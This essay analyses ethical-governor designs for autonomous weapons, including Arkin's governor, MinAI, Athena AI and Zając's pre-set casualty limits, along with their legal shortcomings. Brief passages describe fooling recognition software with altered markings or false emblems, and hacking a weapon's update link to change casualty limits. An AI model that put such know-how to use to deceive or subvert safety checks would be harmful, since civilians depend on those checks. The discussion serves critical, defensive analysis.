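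The governor compares harm with military importance only after that. It starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards positions that would break a prohibition and keeps the remaining one with the least "carnage", an estimate of damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops. If that position would cause more harm than the table permits, the governor moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon passes, there is no attack.

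The search stops at the first weapon that passes, so the governor never checks whether a smaller one might also achieve the objective and spare more civilians. This could breach the attacker's duty under Article 57 to minimise incidental harm, even when the table permits that harm. In the prototype's invented figures for a strike on a small convoy, a GBU-12 bomb was 90 percent effective and could hurt civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile was only 20 percent effective, but could hurt civilians only within 20 feet.

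### What is fixed, and who can change the rest

The designers kept two databases. Prohibitions from the laws of war went into long-term memory, and changing them took "two-key" permission, so no one person could do it. The rules of engagement, including the kill zones where the weapon was allowed to attack, went into short-term memory, which planners filled for each mission. Every constraint had an on/off flag. Each target also had a level of "military necessity" from 1 to 5, by which the group meant its importance to the mission, so the level stands in for military advantage.

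A second program, the responsibility advisor, controlled who could launch the weapon. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe how an operator logs in with a military ID number and a training date, picks a mission that a commander has already approved, and accepts the obligations to use force one at a time. The program displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. The operator then types their name to accept responsibility.

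During the mission, one person can stop the weapon at once without giving a reason. To make it fire when the governor forbids it, the operator must first acknowledge each rule that the attack would break. Two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must then send coded approval. The software reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wiser to leave out this kind of override, so that the system could err only towards holding fire.

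The published logic has a flaw, however, because an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose an operator stops an attack that the governor had allowed, and a minute later the enemy surrenders, so the governor forbids the attack too. If the override is still on, it now reverses the governor's refusal, and the weapon may fire. A finished system would presumably keep an order to stop separate from an order to fire, but anyone copying the logic as printed would have to add that.

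The project also produced an "ethical adaptor", which changes the weapon's behaviour after launch. When an attack causes clearly more harm than the governor predicted, the adaptor adds to a running score that its designers call guilt (they stress that the robot feels nothing). The amount added is

guilt = a × (β − θ)

Here β is a weighted total of friendly casualties, civilian casualties, and any civilian casualties or damage beyond what the target's necessity level allowed. The threshold θ is set for each robot at the start, and a is a factor between 0 and 1. As the score rises, the weapons switch off, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, the robot cannot attack until a review is done, unless operators explicitly take responsibility for overriding this restriction.

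The score never falls during a mission, so the adaptor restricts total harm, which a casualty limit on each strike does not. But *a* is smaller for more important missions, so the same deaths add less guilt. The adaptor also reacts only after people have died and somebody has found out. In one simulated mission, no civilian casualties were expected when the aircraft dropped a bomb, and soldiers on the ground had to report that two civilians were dead.

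### The table of permitted harm

The table below is the adjustable part of the governor. "Collateral damage" is the designers' term for incidental harm.

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
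| 5 (highest) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Rows 3 and 4 are identical, so moving a target between those levels changes nothing. More seriously, the designers did not define "low", "medium" or "high", so whoever defines them would decide how many people the weapon could kill.

Level 1 works like a casualty limit of zero, while Level 5 has no limit because it permits "high" damage, the table's highest category. Only the prohibitions still protect civilians at that level. Before launch, the operator is supposed to see how planners established a target's necessity, but the table doesn't restrict who may assign Level 5.

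A US military lawyer, Jason Wright, later proposed a similar grid for human legal advisers. Wright had advised a general's staff in Iraq and found that lawyers had no shared method for deciding what was excessive. Wright (2012), in *‘Excessive’ ambiguity*, grades both sides as marginal, moderate or substantial:

| Military advantage | Marginal harm | Moderate harm | Substantial harm |
|---|---|---|---|
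| Marginal | Proportionate (refrain in counterinsurgency) | Excessive | Clearly excessive |
| Moderate | Proportionate | Proportionate (refrain in counterinsurgency) | Excessive |
| Substantial | Clearly proportionate | Proportionate | Proportionate? (refrain in counterinsurgency) |

Wright suggests that armed forces define the table's columns, and gives an example in which zero or one expected civilian casualty counts as marginal, two to four as moderate, and five or more as substantial. The notes on counterinsurgency reflect policy: under American doctrine, commanders fighting for the population's trust would hold back when harm and advantage are equal, even though the attack would be lawful.

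The question mark in the last corner reflects a legal dispute. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, incidental losses should never be extensive, while another group of experts thinks a large enough advantage can justify them. Wright would resolve the doubt in favour of civilians, but the governor's table allows the attack in the equivalent corner. Because the software must either fire or hold fire, its programmer has to choose an answer even though lawyers still disagree.

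Even when the columns are defined, a single estimate can fall in two of them. In Wright's example, enemy soldiers with a tank hold a bridge beside a block of flats, and a strike would probably kill or seriously wound between four and nine residents. By the sample figures, four is moderate and nine is substantial.

### A funeral and a convoy

The designers demonstrated the governor with a simulated drone searching for small groups of enemy troops and vehicles to attack. The first test re-enacted a 2006 incident in which the American military declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The drone detected enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery inside a kill zone, and the control system ordered an attack. The governor classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark, suppressed the attack and reported the reason.

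A prohibition blocked the attack before the governor reached the table, so raising the necessity level to 5 would have made no difference. A fixed protection should work this way. But the programmed rule is broader than the law it came from. The legal text in the constraint forbids attacking cultural property, while the software blocks attacks on anything near it. The broader rule favors restraint, but an enemy who learned of it could avoid attack by meeting in cemeteries.

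In the second test the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition blocks attacking the convoy itself, and the obligation to engage convoys applies, so the governor searches for a way to attack. It rejects release positions that would damage the hospital, which a prohibition forbids, and those that would damage the apartment building, because the target isn't important enough to justify that harm. It finds a position for the GBU-12 that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and it allows the attack.

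The hospital and the apartment building both escape damage, but only the hospital's protection is fixed. At level 5, the governor could have accepted damage to the apartments. The designers set these missions at level 2, which permits only "low" damage, although they also called the convoy's necessity moderate. If level 2 is right, "low" damage includes the possible deaths of everyone in a taxi.

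### The air-defence vehicle again

The same table can be applied to the invented example of an air-defence vehicle beside a block of flats once someone supplies the missing definitions. If the planners' ten-point score is halved, an advantage of 8 becomes necessity level 4, and an advantage of 2 becomes level 1. Under Wright's figures for the columns, one expected death is low, two to four is medium, and five or more is high.

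| Situation | Expected deaths | Governor, level kept up to date | Governor, level left at 4 | Wright's matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 2 (medium) | Allows | Allows | Proportionate |
| A: missiles spent | 2 (medium) | Blocks | Allows | Excessive |
| B: families return | 12 (high) | Blocks | Blocks | Proportionate? |
| C: crew surrenders | 2 (medium) | Blocks (prohibition) | Blocks (prohibition) | Not reached, because the crew is no longer a lawful target |

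Change A affects the result only if someone lowers the necessity level. The governor gathers new evidence every cycle about the target and what is near it, but planners set the necessity level. If they leave it at 4, the governor treats an empty launcher the same as a loaded one. The table's rows for levels 3 and 4 are identical, so the level has to fall to 2 or below to change the result. A commander could also stop the attack without using the table by withdrawing the obligation to attack such vehicles.

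The governor can respond to Change B by itself if it detects the families. It would first look for a position or a smaller weapon that reduced the harm to "medium", and would block the attack only if it found none. At level 5 it would allow the attack despite twelve expected deaths. In Change C the prohibition blocks the attack on the crew at any level, provided the weapon recognises that they have surrendered.

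### What the design takes for granted

That last condition applies to nearly everything the governor does. Arkin and colleagues assume that a weapon can tell lawful targets from protected people and reliably measure how certain it is. They concede that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they expect machines to surpass people eventually. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the question of how anyone can ensure that the robot classifies a situation correctly. The governor can't ensure this. If the camera misses a white flag, the prohibition on attacking people who surrender is never triggered. If planners lower the certainty threshold, the weapon will accept targets it is less certain about, even though every prohibition stays in place.

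The hospital rule has a different fault. It repeats the Geneva wording that civilian hospitals may in no circumstances be the object of attack, but the published constraints omit how a hospital can lose its protection under Article 13 of the Protocol. This makes the weapon stricter than the law, which is the safer mistake. But if an enemy fired from a hospital and ignored a warning, the remaining option would be to override the rule. Because the rule covers hospitals in general, overriding it could expose every other hospital within range.

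The necessity level is the weakest of the three, because a mistake there can make the weapon too permissive. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) objects that no known ethical governor could make the inference needed to judge whether a response is proportionate. The objection is fair, and the prototype does not really attempt that inference. People decide how important the target is and how much harm each level permits, and the software looks up the answer. That might be acceptable for a ten-minute flight, but over several hours the level may become badly out of date. The design includes a link for outside intelligence, but somebody still has to notice the change and send an updated level.

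### Arkin's case for machines

Arkin's main reply to critics is that autonomous weapons should be compared with human soldiers. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, 2010) gives six reasons why machines might one day follow the law better than soldiers do. They need not shoot first to protect themselves. They could carry better sensors, and they feel no fear or anger. They could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the habit of bending new information to fit what one already believes, which may have contributed to an American warship shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They can combine information faster than people, and a robot working beside soldiers could report violations, which might deter some.

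He cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, published in 2006, in which about 10 percent of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants.

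These figures show that soldiers often fall short, but they contain no evidence about machines. They also concern harm done in anger, which the governor would be well placed to prevent because its software has no anger. Much of the harm in the American and Israeli cases came instead from a poor casualty estimate, as in Mosul, or from high limits on permitted harm, as reportedly in Gaza. A governor with the same casualty estimate or the same limits in its table could also have approved those strikes.

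Arkin has never claimed that the prototype was ready for use. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he calls the work "baby-steps" and expects machines to outperform soldiers first in highly specific situations, though "not soon and not easily". He considers a ban premature and probably unenforceable, but supports a moratorium on deployment until the weapons meet international standards. He thinks there might even be a moral duty to use the weapons if they proved better than soldiers at sparing civilians.

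Others dispute whether better compliance would make autonomous weapons acceptable. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argue against these weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people do. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges the idea that they are unacceptable because they are not human, including the claim that machines could never comply with the law because they lack human understanding and compassion. An outdated necessity level permits too much harm whether or not one objects to autonomous weapons in principle.

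### What became of the governor

The US Army Research Office paid for the project with a three-year grant of $300,000, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Arkin told the magazine that this was far less than his earlier military grants. He also said that researchers get "little or no feedback" after handing in such a project, and that he did not know whether the Pentagon would ever use the design.

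Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), records that the team met all its goals and tested the software as a prototype in simulation. It also includes an online survey of soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public. Fifty-six percent of respondents found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in open warfare or covert operations. Two-thirds wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 59 percent thought a robot should be able to refuse an order it found unethical, as the governor was built to do.

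The idea has since spread mainly outside weapons. In a chapter for UNODA (2017), the United Nations disarmament office, Arkin describes a governor for a small robot that steps in when relations between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver start to go wrong. He also judged that ethical software like this was "likely a decade or two away" from feasible use in battle. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) applies the approach to robots that handle objects, combining a continuous estimate of risk with a check against explicit rules. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces its design to Arkin's but faults governors for judging one action at a time. It proposes keeping a running total of departures from acceptable behaviour, which it calls "mechanical guilt", although Arkin's adaptor had already kept a guilt score for a whole mission.

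MinAI, a later and narrower proposal for weapons, would have software recognise only protected symbols, protected sites and surrender, with no table of permitted harm.

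## MinAI, a proposal to recognise only protected symbols, sites and surrender

Arkin's governor had to judge a whole attack, including whether the target was important enough to justify the expected harm. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) propose software that does much less. It would make a weapon abandon its attack when it recognises a protected emblem, a protected site or a signal of surrender. They call this "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, and put the governor towards the other end of a scale, which they call MaxAI. MinAI has only prohibitions and doesn't measure military advantage or count civilians, so its designers don't have to decide how many civilian deaths a target would justify.

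### How the weapon would work

People choose the target in the usual way, and the weapon receives the target data from outside. As the weapon approaches, its software searches the area the attack would affect for protected symbols such as the red cross, signs of surrender (which may include a radio beacon), and hospitals, schools and religious sites. Planners could load the locations of these sites beforehand. Scholz and Galliott's *AI in Weapons*, the conference version of the paper, mentions wounded people and others out of the fight only as a possible addition.

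If the software unexpectedly finds a protected symbol, a protected site or a sign of surrender, the weapon abandons its order and follows a failsafe instruction. Galliott and Scholz don't specify the instruction, but it might be to crash in an empty field. The system keeps a log so that people can review the decision later.

The check applies only to protected objects that planners did not expect. Galliott and Scholz introduce this limit to deal with false emblems, but any weapon with such a check would need it. Suppose planners want to attack an ammunition depot and know that a clinic stands 300 metres away. If every red cross in view stopped the weapon, it could not attack the depot, however carefully the planners had designed the attack to spare the clinic.

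The same limit provides the proposal's only human override, which planners use before launch by treating an emblem as expected. The proposal describes no way to overrule the weapon once it has aborted, and doesn't specify who may declare an emblem expected. Changing a prohibition in Arkin's governor took two people, but under MinAI it seems that one planner could switch off a hospital's protection for that attack by editing the target data.

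MinAI is stricter than the law about unexpected objects. If an ambulance stops beside a tank, the law could still permit an attack on the tank if the military gain were large enough, but MinAI would abort it.

### Why the authors prefer the narrower aim

Galliott and Scholz think engineers could build much of MinAI with technology that existed in 2018. Finding a red cross in an image is a standard recognition task. Recognising surrender is harder, but they expected steady improvement.

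They also argue that a simple rule keeps the moral decision closer to people. Engineers and lawyers decide in advance that the weapon must not hit a marked ambulance, and the software only has to recognise one. A MaxAI system must interpret many inputs and resolve conflicts between rules, which gives it more chances to kill someone by mistake. They conclude that building MinAI is a moral duty, while building MaxAI is "supererogatory", meaning good but not obligatory.

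The MinAI proposal cited a failed Microsoft chatbot and crashes of self-driving cars as signs that neural networks were too unreliable for open environments, but AI has improved enormously since. That argument also counted against MinAI, which would rely on neural networks too. The proposal's better argument is that MinAI can only stop attacks. A false detection would make the army forgo an attack, and a missed detection would leave people no worse off than if the weapon had lacked the software.

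Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, describe this as a safety net, because either the operator or the weapon can prevent an attack:

| Operator perceives protection | Weapon perceives protection | If the object really is protected | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No attack | Army loses a lawful attack |
| Yes | No | No attack | Army loses a lawful attack |
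| No | Yes | No attack | Army loses a lawful attack |
| No | No | Unlawful attack | Lawful attack |

Suppose operators overlook one protected object in ten and the weapon overlooks one in five (both figures are invented). If their mistakes are independent, both will overlook the same object in one case out of 50. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since dust or darkness can hide an emblem from both. Operators may also become less careful because the weapon has its own check. If they began to overlook half of all protected objects, then even with independent mistakes both would miss one in ten, the same rate as careful operators without the software. Galliott and Scholz (2020), in *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military*, include complacency among the potential consequences of MinAI.

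The second check helps less when the weapon is autonomous. The operator makes a judgment at launch, so only the weapon can detect an ambulance that arrives ten minutes later. On the invented figures, it would miss one ambulance in five.

### False emblems and fooled cameras

An enemy could paint a red cross on a tank to avoid attack. Galliott and Scholz call this perfidy, the treacherous abuse of legal protection, which Article 37 of Additional Protocol I restricts. Article 38 fits the case better, because it forbids improper use of the emblem even if nobody is killed or captured. Galliott and Scholz reply that an army can ask the Red Cross about suspicious sites, and that a new emblem is conspicuous to anyone watching a wide area. Once planners know that an emblem is false, it is no longer unexpected, so it doesn't stop the weapon. Devitt and colleagues add that good software would detect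 the outline of the tank as well as the cross. It could also check for an official Red Cross beacon and consult satellite images of military forces nearby.

These replies work better before launch than after. A weapon without a communications link can't consult the Red Cross, and if it detects both a tank and a cross, someone must have already decided which detection takes priority. Sparing the tank is the safer rule. But if false emblems became common, commanders would be tempted to disable the check, which would put real ambulances at risk.

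Small alterations can also mislead recognition software. In one experiment that Galliott and Scholz discuss, researchers added markings resembling wear to stop signs, and the software classified every sign as a 45 mph speed limit. An enemy might similarly disguise the cross on a hospital, or paint one that only a weapon would recognise. A second team tested the same signs on a detector, which finds an object in a scene before classifying it, and the detector made no errors. Galliott and Scholz think the first team's result came partly from using perfectly cropped images. One failed attack doesn't show that every attack will fail, and they ask for more research. They also want the code and training images made public, so that others can find weaknesses and poorer countries can use the software.

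Ordinary conditions may be a bigger problem than deception. Devitt and colleagues point out that many modern forces use infrared sensors, which may not show a coloured marking clearly. They also discuss the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, which went ahead although the hospital was on the no-strike list. A weapon that checked its target against a current copy of the list might have prevented that attack even if it couldn't detect an emblem.

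### People without emblems

Most civilians carry no emblem. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem (2023)* argues that an autonomous weapon must therefore recognise protected people by their condition, such as being wounded, unarmed or surrendering. This would shift some responsibility from the people who need protection to the attacker.

MinAI's supporters can answer that it only supplements normal targeting. People still assess the danger to civilians before they order an attack, and the software may catch something they missed. This answer is fair for a missile that somebody has aimed at a particular building, but much weaker for a weapon that finds its own targets from a target profile, since perhaps nobody has looked at the people around each target.

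Even when people choose every target, MinAI would not prevent most civilian casualties. Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties, which attributed the vast majority to people either failing to notice civilians or mistaking them for fighters. Recognising protected symbols would help only where the victims were near one. Galliott and Scholz themselves mention a guided bomb that hit a railway bridge as a passenger train crossed. A passenger train displays no protected symbol, so MinAI would not have stopped the strike.

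The air-defence vehicle beside the block of flats gives the same result. At launch, MinAI allows the attack. After the vehicle has fired all its missiles (Change A), the weapon continues, because it doesn't measure military advantage. After families return to the flats (Change B), it also continues, because an ordinary block of flats has no emblem and isn't on the list of protected sites.

The attack stops only in Change C, in which the crew surrenders, and only if the weapon recognises the surrender. It might recognise people standing in the open with their hands up. A crew still inside the vehicle would probably need a beacon. The proposal doesn't specify whether the weapon could resume its attack on the vehicle once the crew had moved away.

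### When a marked site has lost its protection

A hospital can lose its legal protection while the red cross is still on its roof, and software that recognises only the cross can't detect the loss. The outcome depends on when the hospital loses protection.

If the hospital loses its protection before launch, planners can treat the emblem as expected and order the attack. The planners, not the weapon, have then judged that the legal conditions are satisfied. If the hospital loses its protection after launch, the weapon still aborts when it detects the cross, and the army forgoes an attack that might have been lawful.

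The danger arises when a hospital regains its protection after launch. Suppose planners record that the enemy is misusing a hospital, and launch a weapon that will arrive in two hours. After one hour the fighters leave, and only patients and staff remain. The weapon still has an instruction to disregard the emblem that should now stop it. Planners could reduce this risk by giving each such instruction an expiry time, say 15 minutes, after which the prohibition would return unless somebody renewed the instruction. A weapon that nobody could contact would then be unsuitable unless it arrived within that time.

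Surrender needs a different rule. Planners may have good reason to expect a false red cross at a particular place, but they can't know beforehand that a soldier who raises their hands will be faking surrender. If they set a weapon to ignore every surrender, they would in effect be ordering that there be no survivors, which Article 40 of the Protocol forbids.

### From MinAI to Athena AI

The main practical system derived from MinAI is Athena AI, an Australian targeting aid. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) reports that its developers used the proposal as an ethical foundation from the start of the project in 2018. A former military legal officer wrote scenarios involving difficult decisions. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers then worked out how software could support the law in each scenario, and produced a 70-page framework that the team reviews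 every six months.

The software recognises protected symbols and signs of surrender, as well as non-combatants and signs of injury, which were not on the original list. It alerts an operator that a person or object is not a lawful target, and displays its confidence and the probability of blast damage. An alert is weaker than MinAI's veto because the operator can disregard it. Roberson and colleagues leave robust testing for later and report no error rates.

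Devitt and colleagues show images from related Australian trials in which software picked out red crosses on the tents and trucks of a mobile military hospital. It also recognised a person with a white flag, another with hands behind their head, and two people with raised hands who were separated from a rifle. The images show that recognition is possible, but not how often the software would miss a surrender in smoke or at night.

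The same technology also helps find targets. Bornstein, Athena AI's chief executive, told the BBC's *On the warpath* that the system helps people identify targets and non-targets but makes no targeting decisions. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge*, Australian controllers who direct air strikes have used it against targets that emerge during operations. Skyborne Technologies, a partner company, lists Athena AI as a subcontractor supplying target recognition for an armed drone under a US Marine Corps contract. Buyers who want help finding targets might not also demand a weapon that can disobey an order.

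### A digital emblem and the recognition of surrender

States have adapted protective emblems to new technology before. In the 1970s they introduced a flashing blue light for medical aircraft, because nobody could see a red cross on the fuselage at night. *A next generation protective emblem (2024)* examines whether the existing emblem is still suitable now that autonomous weapons often start their attacks from far away.

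The ICRC is developing an emblem for computer networks. On 9 July 2026 it presented a prototype made with ETH Zurich, according to Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*. The emblem is a cryptographic signature that identifies the servers and other online infrastructure of Red Cross organisations and medical services. Several national Red Cross societies have tested it, but further trials will take years, and states must still write it into law. The ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026) reports that a conference in Wuzhen, China, recognised the project that November.

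The digital emblem is meant to deter cyberattacks, so it wouldn't stop a drone from hitting an ambulance. It is relevant to MinAI because its signature is much harder to forge than a painted cross. Devitt and colleagues discuss a comparable system for physical objects, called Whiteflag, which would let hospitals and aid convoys announce their position and status in messages whose sender others can verify. Whiteflag had worked in technical tests but still needed operational trials. An army with access to a valid signature could still misuse it, and broadcasting a hospital's position would help an enemy who wanted to attack it. A former ICRC delegate says in Swissinfo's *How do the Geneva conventions work in a cyber war?* that the digital emblem can't prevent an attack, but that attackers could no longer claim they didn't know.

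Soldiers who want to surrender usually have no transmitter, so a weapon also needs to recognise surrender from their behaviour. In *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems*, Nardacci (2026), who founded an advocacy group on the subject, argues that leaving out surrender recognition when it is technically achievable may deserve scrutiny under existing law. Nardacci doesn't claim that the law already requires any particular software. The paper suggests practical tests of what is achievable: a prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment, enough suitable training data, sufficient speed, and independent measurement of missed surrenders and false alarms.

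One of Nardacci's scenarios involves a surveillance drone whose software has no category for surrender. A fighter stops and raises their hands, but the software reports only that the person is still in the threat zone, and the operator approves an attack. A separate category for possible surrender would at least alert the operator. An autonomous weapon with no link to an operator could not alert anyone, so it would have to hold fire whenever surrender was uncertain.

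People can react to a simple signal in about 150 to 300 milliseconds, but they need longer to judge a surrender. Nardacci says a decision about lethal force may take seconds under stress. Software could recognise raised hands sooner, but a missile also needs time to turn away. A soldier who surrenders in the last second of its flight may die even if the software recognises the surrender immediately.

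## Pre-set casualty limits for classes of target

MinAI would make a weapon spare a marked ambulance, but it has no rule about civilians without emblems. A weapon that searches for tanks near villages needs such a rule. Zając, a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, proposes that commanders provide one by setting a casualty limit in advance (Zając 2023). The limit could apply to one named target or to a class of targets, such as enemy tanks in one sector of the front.

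### Dividing the judgment between people and software

A judgment about proportionality has three parts: estimating the harm to civilians, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive. Zając argues that different people can handle each part, and that software can estimate the harm.

He describes that estimate as a matter of physics rather than ethics. An analyst might have to predict whether a bomb aimed at a bridge will also bring down the flats next to it, and armed forces already use programs for this. Like Gillard, Zając would also count people who die later because a strike cut off a city's electricity. A weapon couldn't work out such effects for itself, so staff would load the locations of power stations and waterworks beforehand, with restrictions on attacks near them. But the physics covers only the blast. The estimate for the 2017 Mosul strike failed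 mainly because nobody knew civilians were in the building, which a better model of the explosion would not have revealed.

People would assess the advantage, because it depends on plans that the weapon doesn't know. Destroying one tank may matter little unless the tank blocks a road that an offensive is about to use. But Zając points out that soldiers in small units seldom know those plans either. They destroy a tank because it might kill them, or because the enemy will eventually lose if it runs out of tanks. If soldiers already judge by the type of target, a commander can make the same judgment for a machine in advance.

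People would also decide what is excessive. Zając doubts that anyone can do this precisely, since lives and military gains have no common unit, and he thinks reasonable answers can differ tenfold or more. He adds that commanders tend to overrate their own plans and to value their own troops above foreign civilians. In 2023 he thought no software short of human intelligence could make this judgment.

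### Three solutions

The simplest solution is to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians. Zając's examples are most naval targets, almost all targets in the air, and targets in some land areas, such as deserts and fortified zones. Commanders could also mark out an area and a period in which they expect no civilians. Zając thinks autonomous weapons would still transform air and naval warfare under this restriction.

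His second solution is a limit for one named target. A senior commander decides how many civilian deaths would be excessive for that target, and the weapon compares its own estimate with that number. Pilots already fly missions under such limits, and Zając sees no moral difference in replacing the pilot with a machine. He even sees a benefit, because using a machine avoids the risk that a pilot will lower the estimate out of a desire for the strike to go ahead.

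The third solution is for weapons that find their own targets. Zając writes that every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian lives it is worth sacrificing to destroy a generic target of each class in a given sector. He restricts this to military hardware, such as tanks, artillery and air defences, in a conventional war of attrition.

A pre-set casualty limit has a larger role than the cut-off value that American commanders used, which only determined who could approve a strike. If expected civilian casualties are below the limit, nobody considers the particular attack. If they are above it, the weapon can refer the decision to a commander only if it has a working link to one.

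### How long a judgment lasts

Zając accepts that a judgment made in advance becomes outdated, and he gives each one an "expiry date" that depends on the target. A rail link that supplies an army will probably be just as important tomorrow, but a house that is central to the enemy's defences may lose its importance within an hour. Pilots usually carry out a strike within hours of receiving their orders, or at most a day, and he would set a similar time limit for autonomous weapons.

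The invented air-defence vehicle beside the block of flats shows what an expiry date can and can't do. Suppose the limit is three civilian deaths and, at launch, planners expect two, so the weapon may attack. As with the earlier limit of five, it holds fire if families return to the flats and the estimate rises to 12 (Change B), but it takes no account of a surrender (Change C). If the vehicle has fired all its missiles (Change A), two deaths are still within the limit, so the weapon still attacks and will keep doing so until somebody lowers the limit.

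How soon that happens depends on the kind of limit. If planners set it for this one vehicle, anyone who sees it fire its last missile can ask for a lower number. If they set it for every air-defence vehicle in the sector, they have little reason to change it because one launcher is empty. They might lower it if they learned that the enemy was short of missiles everywhere. But by the next revision, a few days later, this vehicle may well have new missiles. Planners can base an expiry date on how quickly such vehicles generally lose their value, but the date can't account for the state of each one.

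### Whether price tags make a weapon more cautious

Zając argues that pre-set casualty limits would make autonomous weapons more cautious than soldiers. Destroying almost any working tank brings some advantage, because it weakens the enemy's forces. Destroying a particular tank may bring more because of where it stands. The weapon can't detect this extra advantage, so Zając would count it as zero. Suppose commanders would accept one civilian death for an ordinary tank and four for a tank that is holding up an offensive. The weapon would apply the limit of one to both, so it would forgo some attacks that a well-informed soldier could lawfully make.

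However, the weapon also can't detect facts that make a target worth less than usual. It gives those facts no weight, so it permits too much harm.

Zając discusses two such cases. In one, the enemy is about to surrender, so destroying another tank achieves nothing. He replies that the commander either knows about the surrender and can stop using the weapons, or doesn't know and can't be expected to act on it. If the commander knows but can't reach a weapon in time, Zając compares the weapon to a soldier who hasn't heard the news.

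The other case is an abandoned or broken-down vehicle, which he thinks a weapon would probably fail to recognise as such. He concedes that striking one would usually be needless, wouldn't justify harming civilians, and might destroy something his own side could have captured. But soldiers make this mistake too, and destroying the vehicle at least prevents the enemy from recovering it. He would require commanders to take into account how often the weapon makes this mistake.

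It isn't obvious how commanders could set one limit for a class of targets that differ in value. Suppose destroying a working tank justifies at most two civilian deaths, destroying an abandoned one justifies none, and a third of the tanks in the sector are abandoned (all invented figures). If commanders set the limit at two, the weapon may kill up to two civilians for no military gain each time it attacks an abandoned tank. If they set it at zero, the most that an abandoned tank would justify, the weapon can attack only where no civilian deaths are expected. Any limit in between relies on a guess about how many of the tanks are abandoned. So pre-set limits are as cautious as claimed only if commanders base them on the least valuable targets the weapon is likely to meet, and limits that low could permit very few attacks near civilians.

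The value of a class of target also falls as the weapons succeed. Van den Boogaard (2016) points out in *Proportionality and Autonomous Weapons Systems* that once one attack has achieved what an operation needed, the remaining attacks offer less advantage. Zając quotes Homayounnejad's suggestion that programmers could make the expected advantage depend on how many targets the army has already destroyed, or on whether tanks appear singly or in groups. A weapon could count the tanks around it on its own, but it would need a communications link to track what other weapons had destroyed.

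A limit on each strike does not account for how the harm from several strikes can combine. Van den Boogaard imagines a swarm of armed drones attacking moving targets in a city. Each strike is proportionate, but together they start fires that cut off every escape route. He would therefore assess the drones' harm collectively as well as individually, and involve a human commander in the collective assessment.

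### Updating the weapon after launch

The obvious remedy for an outdated limit is to send the weapon a new one. Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, argues that an autonomous weapon needs constant updates on military advantage. Without them it couldn't apply the rule of proportionality or even determine whether an object was still a lawful target, since that also depends partly on military advantage. He doesn't think targeting requires subjective value judgments that a machine couldn't make, so on his view the weapon mainly lacks information.

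Van den Boogaard describes how a network might deliver the updates to the weapon. Headquarters would keep sending it the latest developments at every level of command, and the weapon would send back what it observed, so planners could revise an operation. This could solve Change A. Someone who saw the vehicle fire its last missile would report it, headquarters would lower the limit, and the weapon would turn away.

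The enemy will try to jam or hack that network, and van den Boogaard notes that fear of such interference is one reason armies want autonomous weapons. The weapons may therefore be most useful where updates are least likely to arrive. Hacking could be worse than jamming, since an enemy who gained control of the updates could protect its own tanks by setting every limit to zero, or cause a massacre by raising a limit.

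Zając argues that an army with a working link may still be unable to steer the weapon by remote control, because a few numbers may get through when video can't. The weapon could send its estimate of civilian deaths, and a commander could reply with a decision. If even that fails, or the fighting moves too fast, the weapon has only the limit it carried at launch. He admits that it might then carry out a disproportionate strike, but considers this no more criminal than when a pilot or submarine crew acts on old orders because nobody could reach them.

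The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) is much stricter. It holds that instructions given before an attack are not a sufficient precaution on their own, because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues. It adds that attackers cannot excuse a missing precaution by pointing to the kind of weapon they chose, and that they may have had a duty to use another available weapon if it would have let somebody intervene. This is a good answer to the comparison with the submarine, because a commander who sends a weapon into an area with heavy jamming can foresee that it will lose contact, and can often choose something else.

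The ICRC also wants weapons that users can't supervise and switch off to have a mechanism that destroys or disables them, and a backup that deactivates them once they no longer serve their purpose. A less drastic design would set the casualty limit to zero when it expires. The weapon could still attack a tank in an empty field, but not a tank beside a house if it predicted that the attack would kill someone inside.

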